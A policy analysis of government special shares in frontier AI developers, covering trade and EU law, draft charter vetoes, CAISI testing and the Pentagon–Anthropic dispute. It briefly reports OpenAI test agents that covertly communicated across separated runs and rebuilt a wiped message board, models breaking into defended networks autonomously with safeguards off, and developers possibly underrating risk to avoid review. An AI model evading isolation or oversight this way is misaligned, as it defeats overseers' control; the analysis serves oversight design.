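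A charter that barred foreigners from owning more than 15% of a developer would therefore risk a breach. A veto over any buyer, foreign or American, would not obviously count as such a cap, but another government could argue that it worked as a ban if the holder refused every foreign buyer and accepted every American one.

A restriction on sending model weights abroad might fall under the separate agreement on trade in goods, which generally forbids limits on exports. That agreement would more easily cover weights shipped on a hard drive than weights sent over a network, because WTO members have never agreed on how to classify electronic transmissions. No WTO rule requires a country to let its own companies move their headquarters abroad.

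If a release veto did breach GATS, for example at an American developer owned by a foreign company, the government could rely on an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A WTO panel can test whether the veto is necessary. The government's main evidence would be test results showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### The WTO security exception

The WTO agreements let a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed situations. These include supplying armed forces, dealing with nuclear materials, and acting during war or another "emergency in international relations". The security exceptions in the US agreements with Colombia and Singapore have no such list.

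*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO ruling on how far a panel can review a government's national security defence. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking road and rail shipments from Ukraine to countries such as Kazakhstan. Russia answered that it alone could decide what its security required, and that the panel therefore had no power to hear the dispute.

The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Russia could decide what was necessary, provided it acted in good faith and its measures had at least a plausible connection to the security interest. The panel ruled for Russia because relations between the two countries since 2014 were plainly an emergency and the transit limits were plausibly connected to Russia's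 security interest.

In 2020, a WTO panel found that Saudi Arabia had failed the plausibility test in part of a case brought by Qatar. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar and declined to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was copying a Qatari company's sports channels. The panel accepted that there was an emergency but could not see how declining to prosecute the broadcaster protected Saudi security.

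The American defence in the steel cases failed at the earlier step. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that cheap imports threatened industries the military might need. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. They rejected the American argument that a country alone could decide whether the security exception applied, and held that global excess steel production was not an emergency comparable to war.

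A government defending a special share would have a good argument against a buyer from a country with which it had very tense relations, but a weaker one against a Canadian pension fund. Competition to build the best AI models looks more like the steel problem than a war, unless the government can connect it to a crisis with a particular state. The exception for supplying armed forces might help if the developer has large military contracts, but a veto over its consumer products would be harder to justify under that exception.

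### Appeals that nobody can hear

The 2022 steel rulings never took effect. The United States appealed them to the WTO's Appellate Body in January 2023, but that body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. WTO members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so an appeal can now block a ruling indefinitely. The Russian ruling took effect within weeks because neither side appealed.

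The United States could do the same if it lost a case over a special share, but it would still run some risk of retaliation. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the European Commission to impose countermeasures when another country blocks a ruling in this way. Governments can also retaliate without a ruling, as China did against the Netherlands by imposing export controls.

A European government could not always block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, because the EU, China, Singapore, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. China could therefore get a final ruling in a challenge to a French special share, while Singapore could get one against an American share only if Washington agreed not to appeal.

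### Belgian pipelines and French oil

EU law protects the free movement of capital and the freedom to set up or buy a business in another member state. A special share restricts both because it can deter investors. A government can justify the restriction on grounds such as public security, but not on purely economic grounds, and the restriction must be proportionate.

On June 4, 2002, the EU's Court of Justice upheld Belgium's special shares in two energy companies and struck down France's special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The court accepted both governments' aim of securing energy supplies.

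| Feature | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|
| What the share covered | Sales, pledges or changes of use of pipelines and other strategic assets, plus management decisions that conflicted with energy policy | Shareholdings above a tenth, a fifth or a third, plus sales or pledges of majority stakes in four named subsidiaries |
| How the state acted | The company decided, and the minister could then object | Investors needed approval in advance; the state could oppose the asset deals |
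| Permitted grounds | A threat to the country's energy policy aims | No specific criteria |
| Deadlines and review | Strict time limits, written reasons and effective review by courts | Discretion too broad for investors to know when the state would refuse |

The court rejected the French share even though its asset veto covered only four named subsidiaries, because France could use the veto without meeting any stated condition. It upheld Belgium's share because of several limits in combination, including criteria that a judge could apply. Two years earlier, the court had rejected a French rule requiring approval for foreign investments that threatened "public policy and public security", because investors could not tell which investments it covered. An AI charter that required consent for anything affecting "national security" would have the same fault.

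Four requirements follow from the Belgian ruling, and an AI share could meet them:

- The share should name what it protects. "The weights of models trained above a stated amount of computing" is better than "strategic technology".
- It should give objective grounds for refusal, such as inadequate security at the recipient's data centre.
- The state should have a short, fixed time to object.
- It should have to give reasons that a court can review.

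The court has also preferred a power to object after a company makes a decision to a requirement for prior approval, because an objection interferes less with the company's freedom. This works for pipelines, which stay in place while a minister decides whether to object. With model weights, the objection would have to come before the transfer. A European government could narrow the restriction by requiring the company to wait a few days between deciding to transfer the weights and copying them.

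### Why putting the share in a charter is not enough

Britain's special share in the airport operator BAA let the government refuse consent to the sale of certain airports, and the company's articles capped any investor's votes at 15%. Britain argued that these restrictions did not breach EU law because they were ordinary terms in a private company's constitution, which investors could accept or decline. In 2003 the European Court of Justice rejected the argument because the state had created the restrictions and they discouraged investment from other member states.

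The Netherlands lost in court in 2006 over its special shares in the telecoms company KPN and the postal company TPG. It argued that the TPG share protected a basic postal service, but the share's vetoes covered much more than that service and had no precise criteria. A deployment veto meant to stop dangerous models could fail for the same reason if it also covered harmless updates.

If France took a special share in Mistral, a French AI developer, it would face EU rules on free movement of capital and freedom of establishment. The Dutch company ASML, a large shareholder in Mistral, could rely on the capital rules. An American company trying to buy control might have less protection. Free movement of capital extends to investors from outside the EU, but the EU Court of Justice often treats the purchase of a controlling stake as a question of establishment, and that freedom belongs to EU citizens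 and companies.

### EU screening of investment in AI

A European government may not need a special share to block a foreign purchase. The EU's 2019 investment screening regulation lists AI among the critical technologies that governments may consider when they review investments from outside the bloc, though it doesn't require them to review any. Governments share information about these deals, and the European Commission and other member states can comment, but the country receiving the investment makes the final decision.

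In December 2025 the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on a replacement for the 2019 regulation on screening foreign investment. The new rules will require every member state to screen investments in a common list of sensitive areas, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. They will also cover purchases that a non-EU investor makes through an EU subsidiary. They apply only 18 months after they enter into force, so the 2019 regulation still governed reviews in December 2026.

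Governments need to take special care when restricting purchases made through EU subsidiaries. In the *Xella* case, Hungary had blocked a Hungarian company from buying a quarry business because the buyer was owned, through companies in Germany and Luxembourg, by a company in Bermuda. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the buyer could still rely on the freedom of establishment, and that local supplies of gravel, sand and clay were not important enough to justify the refusal. A government could make a much better case for keeping frontier model weights from hostile actors, but it would need evidence about the buyer beyond the fact that it has a foreign parent.

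## Comparing the cases: triggers, holder and procedure for an AI share

Governments have blocked or supervised company decisions under very different powers. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Duration | Review or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel share | Listed decisions on plants, investment, headquarters and other matters | President Trump or his designee, later Treasury and Commerce | None reported | No end date, but some vetoes expire between 2027 and 2035 | Courts can review the agreement's terms but not the president's security findings |
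| Export order on Anthropic | Access to two models by any foreign national | Commerce secretary | Immediate effect | 18 days | Claims that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution |
| British investment law | Purchase of shares, influence or an asset | Cabinet Office minister | 30 working days to clear a deal or call it in | One review per deal | Orders must be necessary and proportionate |
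| Dutch order on Nexperia | Decisions that might harm capacity, knowledge or continuity | Economics minister | None reported | One year at most, suspended after 50 days | Questions in parliament |
| Chinese order on Manus | Foreign purchase | State planning agency | None reported; the order came four months after the sale | No end date | None reported |
| OpenAI's Class N stock | Sales, mission changes and some charter changes | OpenAI Foundation | None, though two states get 21 days' notice | While the foundation holds the stock | California can go to court over its memorandum |
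| Belgian energy shares | Sales and changes of use of pipelines, some management decisions | Minister | Strict time limits | While the state holds the shares | Written reasons and court review |

Belgium and Britain offer the best examples of procedure, because their ministers had a fixed time to act and a standard to meet. They are less useful for AI itself, since no government in the table had a standing right to approve a model before its release. A veto over dangerous capabilities therefore has the least precedent and needs the most careful drafting.

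### Draft terms

These terms are for a frontier developer incorporated in Delaware. They assign the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models.

| | Change of control | Weights abroad | Dangerous capabilities | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs consent | Any deal, or set of linked deals, that lets someone else direct the developer or carry on its work | Putting a copy of covered weights in another country or in the hands of a foreign organisation | Releasing a model against CAISI's advice, and two uses of a top-rated model inside the company | Moving the legal seat, headquarters or main research abroad, or closing a main research site |
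| Threshold | A majority of likely votes, most board seats, power over training, release or security, or a technology deal plus key staff | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless CAISI has exempted them | Material help with a mass-casualty weapon, or the ability to break into a well-defended network | For staff moves, a fifth of researchers and engineers within a year |
| Evidence from the company | Contracts, the buyer's owners and allies, plans for research staff | Security audit of the site, list of people with access, local laws on seizure | Its own test results, and access for CAISI with safeguards on and off | Staffing plan and a list of the technology that would move |
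| Deadline | 30 working days | 20 working days | 30 days for CAISI to test, then 14 days for the holder | 30 working days |
| If the holder is silent | Consent | Refusal | Refusal | Consent |
| Remedy for breach | The company's act is void and the buyer's votes are suspended | A technical lock, then a court order and contract penalties | A court order to withdraw the model or cut its access | The company's act is void, and a court can order it to reverse the move |

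Five more rules would apply to every trigger:

- The share is the only one of its class. It carries no dividend, general vote or board seat, and the holder may not sell it or give it up without an act of Congress.
- The vetoes also cover acts by subsidiaries or a new parent company, and acts carried out through a merger, conversion or any other route.
- The holder may refuse only because of a specific risk to national security or of mass casualties, and never because of the political views in a model's output. It may not trade its consent for anything outside the request.
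- A named official signs each decision and gives the company written reasons.
- The share lapses if CAISI finds, three years in a row, that the company no longer trains frontier models.

The 10²⁶ figure comes from the export rule that Commerce deleted in November. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, works well for this trigger because a developer can calculate it before training ends, so the duty to guard the weights applies from the first copy. But a fixed figure would cover more and more old models, so CAISI should exempt any model whose weights would give a recipient nothing it couldn't already download.

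A charter can make an unauthorised transfer void but is poorly suited to imposing fines, so a separate contract should set the penalties. Preventing such a transfer matters more than penalising it, so the company's systems should block any export of covered weights until two people approve it, one of whom has checked that the holder consented.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should count on a power to stop a system until that power has been used or tested under independent observation. The company and the holder should therefore rehearse a blocked transfer and an emergency withdrawal every year.

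### Deciding which models are dangerous

Compute is a much worse guide to what a model can do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that many compute thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models. These models owed much of their ability to further training after the initial run, which the people who set the thresholds had not anticipated.

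A trigger based on compute can miss large differences in hacking ability between models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two Astra models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three models probably exceed the 10²⁵ operations in Senator Sanders's bill, so a trigger set at that level would have treated them alike.

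A trigger based on OpenAI's own risk ratings would have covered the two stronger models. OpenAI had rated both "Critical" for cyber risk, and the AI Security Institute says its results support that rating. A developer can also rate its model long before an outside tester gets access. But if a high rating can block a launch, the developer has a reason to rate the next model lower or rewrite the scale.

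The charter should therefore let the developer's rating of a model add to the company's duties but never reduce them. The company would have to wait for CAISI's result if it gave a model the top rating, but a low rating would not exempt the model from testing. The charter should also lock in the rating scale that was in force when the company issued the share, and require the holder's consent to loosen it.

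Government tests are harder for a company to influence, and one agency can compare rival developers' models. The results still have to be read with the test conditions in mind. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company.

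CAISI should test each model with its safeguards on and with them off, because the holder needs the two results for different decisions. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing, as Ball notes. The holder should therefore base decisions about transferring weights on the result without safeguards. Customers of an online service have to get past the safeguards, so a decision on an ordinary release should depend on how well they withstand attacks by skilled testers. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the holder should base that release decision on the result without safeguards too.

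The charter should describe the harm and leave the choice of test to CAISI. In April 2026, the British institute reported the first model to complete an attack on its small, weakly defended network. Eight months later, two models had beaten its hardest network, so a charter that named the April test would already need rewriting.

Describing the harm leaves room for argument about words such as "material" and "well-defended". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, similarly complains that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. CAISI should publish its criteria before it tests a model, so that a company can predict the result and a judge can check whether the agency followed those criteria.

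If CAISI does not finish a test on time, the developer should be free to launch the model unless it has given the model its top risk rating. This would keep an understaffed agency from holding up every product, while still requiring a completed test for any model the developer considers critical.

The holder should be able to consent to part of a release. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result. A model that can find a way into a network can also help the network's owner block it. Consenting to access for vetted security teams would give them a head start while the developer improves its safeguards for everyone else.

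### Models that stay inside the company

A veto on public release does not cover the risks from a dangerous model that a company uses without releasing. Thieves might steal the weights, the model might attack outside systems during a test, or the company might use it to build a more capable successor. The veto could also increase these risks, because a developer that expects a refusal can keep its best model for its own research.

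The 2026 escape of OpenAI's test agents shows how late a company may realise something is wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The agents had been communicating across runs that were supposed to stay separate. OpenAI wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

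Ball argues for regulating the company rather than the model, so that the rules cover everything the company develops, whether for the public or for its own use. The holder of a special share cannot control all of that without running the company. A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions about training data, tests and access, and an official who approved all of them would in effect be the head of research.

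The draft therefore requires consent for only two internal uses of a model with the developer's top rating:

- giving the model live access to the internet;
- letting it change its own training or safeguards, or those of a successor, without a person approving each change.

The developer would also have to tell the holder within two working days of giving a model its top rating. The holder would then have 14 days to answer a request for either use. A developer could try to avoid these rules by giving a model a low rating, so CAISI should be able to inspect the evidence behind any rating, including ratings of unreleased models.

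### When the state is also a customer

The Defense Department has classified intelligence and many weapons experts, which are reasons to make it the holder. But it also buys frontier AI, and its dispute with Anthropic shows how a customer might use a veto.

In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the department. That autumn, officials demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude "for all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

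On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Defense Department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

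Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, and it had since abandoned most of that memorandum's reasoning. The judge also noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.

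The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other label, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

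On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse wrote that it would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

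Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, reasonably objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, which the judge agreed it may do, but it doesn't justify letting the Pentagon decide whether the supplier may sell its models to anyone else.

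If Hegseth had held a special share in Anthropic that February, he could have refused consent to the company's next model until it gave up the two restrictions. The draft forbids that kind of trade, but the company would have to prove why he refused. The appeals court's ruling suggests that some judges would accept a plausible security reason. The company would be better protected if the holder had no contract with it.

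### Choosing the holder

The president is a poor choice for the same reason, since every federal customer answers to him. A president can act quickly and has to face voters, but a refusal would be hard to challenge because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the main statute for challenging federal agencies does not cover the president's own decisions.

Commerce already has much of what the share's holder would need. It runs export controls and houses CAISI, and one of its officials decides whether to grant consent at U.S. Steel. But it must also promote American industry, and in June its secretary cut off two models without giving the developer specific reasons. Treasury chairs CFIUS and knows how to investigate a buyer. It has much less experience judging models, and if it also held the government's stakes in AI companies, it would have a financial interest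 in their success.

CAISI would understand the models best. But if it held the veto, officials who wanted a particular decision could press it to adjust its test results, and developers might become less open with its testers. It also has no special knowledge of mergers or corporate ownership.

An independent commission would keep the decision separate from both purchasing and testing. Senator Sanders's bill offers a usable model, a commission whose members serve fixed terms and cannot own interests in AI companies. The commission holding the special share should not also manage a public stake. Its members could not count on legal protection against dismissal, since in 2025 Trump removed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a statute that allowed removal only for cause.

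A commission created by Congress is still the best holder. A three-member panel could decide on releases within 14 days, while the full commission handled sales and relocations. CAISI would supply the test results, and the Defense Department and intelligence agencies would advise in writing but have no vote. Until Congress acts, Treasury would be the best holder if it had legal authority to hold the share and owned no stake in the developer.

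Congress should also decide where a company can challenge the government's refusal to consent. A Delaware court can rule on whether the charter requires consent, but nobody can sue the federal government there without Congress's permission, which a charter cannot give.

### A law for every developer

Congress could instead give an agency the power to block dangerous models from any developer. Two frontier developers have proposed federal laws but disagree about that power.

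In late November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber and other risks. The government could then block a release or even a training run, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. He would base limits on a model's capabilities, allowing more capable models only with matching safeguards.

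OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would also require the most capable models to undergo a government test before release. CAISI would run the test and recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them.

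| Decision | OpenAI's blueprint | Amodei's proposal | What a share would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | A test, with no power to block | Government can block | A veto under OpenAI's plan, little under Amodei's |
| Use inside the company | Periodic outside assessments | Government can block training | Consent for two risky uses under OpenAI's plan, little under Amodei's |
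| Transfer of weights abroad | Security rules for unreleased weights | Not one of the five principles | Consent before each transfer |
| Change of control | Not covered | Not one of the five principles | Consent whatever the buyer's nationality |
| Relocation | Not covered | Not one of the five principles | Consent |

A law like Amodei's would be a much better way to regulate releases than a share. A share in OpenAI would not cover an equally dangerous model from Google or xAI, and it would put OpenAI at a disadvantage for having agreed to it.

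The case for a share is stronger for decisions about sales, model weights and relocation. These decisions concern one company's assets and owners, so a veto is useful even if the company's rivals aren't subject to one. Congress could still cover them by statute, as Britain has done for sales, but a share would remain in the company's charter if a later Congress repealed the statute.

The prospects for a law are uncertain. Amodei's ideas have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Parekh notes that any bill still needs the president's signature. The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super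 Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

A government could therefore ask for all four triggers now and let one expire later. The charter could end the dangerous-capabilities veto on the day a federal agency gets the power to block any frontier developer's releases and internal uses. A law that only required testing, like OpenAI's, would not end it.

### Three requests from one developer

Suppose Halden, a fictional Delaware developer, has issued this share and has no other special classes of stock. One Monday, it sends the holder three requests. It wants to sell 30% of its voting stock to a foreign state's investment fund, put its newest model's weights in a data centre in that country, and release the model to the public. Halden has given the model its highest cyber-risk rating.

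The sale may not need consent, because the fund would not gain control on its own. Halden's shareholders usually cast 75% of the possible votes, so the fund's 30% would be 40% of the votes cast, and it would choose only one of nine directors. But if an allied investor owned another 8%, the two would have 38 of every 75 votes cast, just over half. The draft counts allies together, so the sale could then need consent.

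The contract also gives the fund a veto over Halden's annual computing budget. That would let the fund block a training run, so the sale does count as a change of control. Halden can wait up to six weeks for an answer or remove the veto. It removes the veto, so the sale no longer needs consent under the share. CFIUS can still review the purchase because the buyer is foreign.

Halden needs consent for the data centre, even though it would own the machines, because a copy of the weights would leave the country. Halden submits its security audit, which shows good protection against outside hackers. The holder objects that local law lets the host government seize equipment without a court order. In CAISI's tests, the model without its safeguards broke into a well-defended network, so whoever seized the weights could use them to do the same.

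The holder refuses within the four weeks allowed and gives that reason. It offers consent for an older model that CAISI considers much less capable. Halden can still serve customers in that country from its American data centres, with slightly slower responses. If the holder had not replied, the weights would also have stayed where they were.

The release takes longest. Because Halden gave the model its own top rating, the release must wait for CAISI, which has 30 days to test the model. The testers find a way around the safeguards in two days, and CAISI advises against a public release. The holder then has 14 days to decide. It consents to a release for vetted security teams but refuses a general release until Halden fixes the weakness. Halden launches the limited version about six weeks after its request.

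After Halden fixes the weakness, CAISI retests the model and withdraws its advice. Halden can now release the model without asking the holder. Meanwhile, its engineers want to connect the model to the internet for research. This requires separate consent because the fix only prevents misuse by customers, and the model could still attack other systems during a test.

If a rival without a special share releases an equally capable model in week five, criminals can use that model and Halden loses customers. The holder could consent to Halden's release early, but that would add a second model with a known weakness. Some customers may also leave for models that no American official can withdraw. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that greater government leverage over releases makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. The refusals on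 weights and control would still have kept Halden's newest model out of the foreign data centre and prevented the fund from controlling its computing budget.
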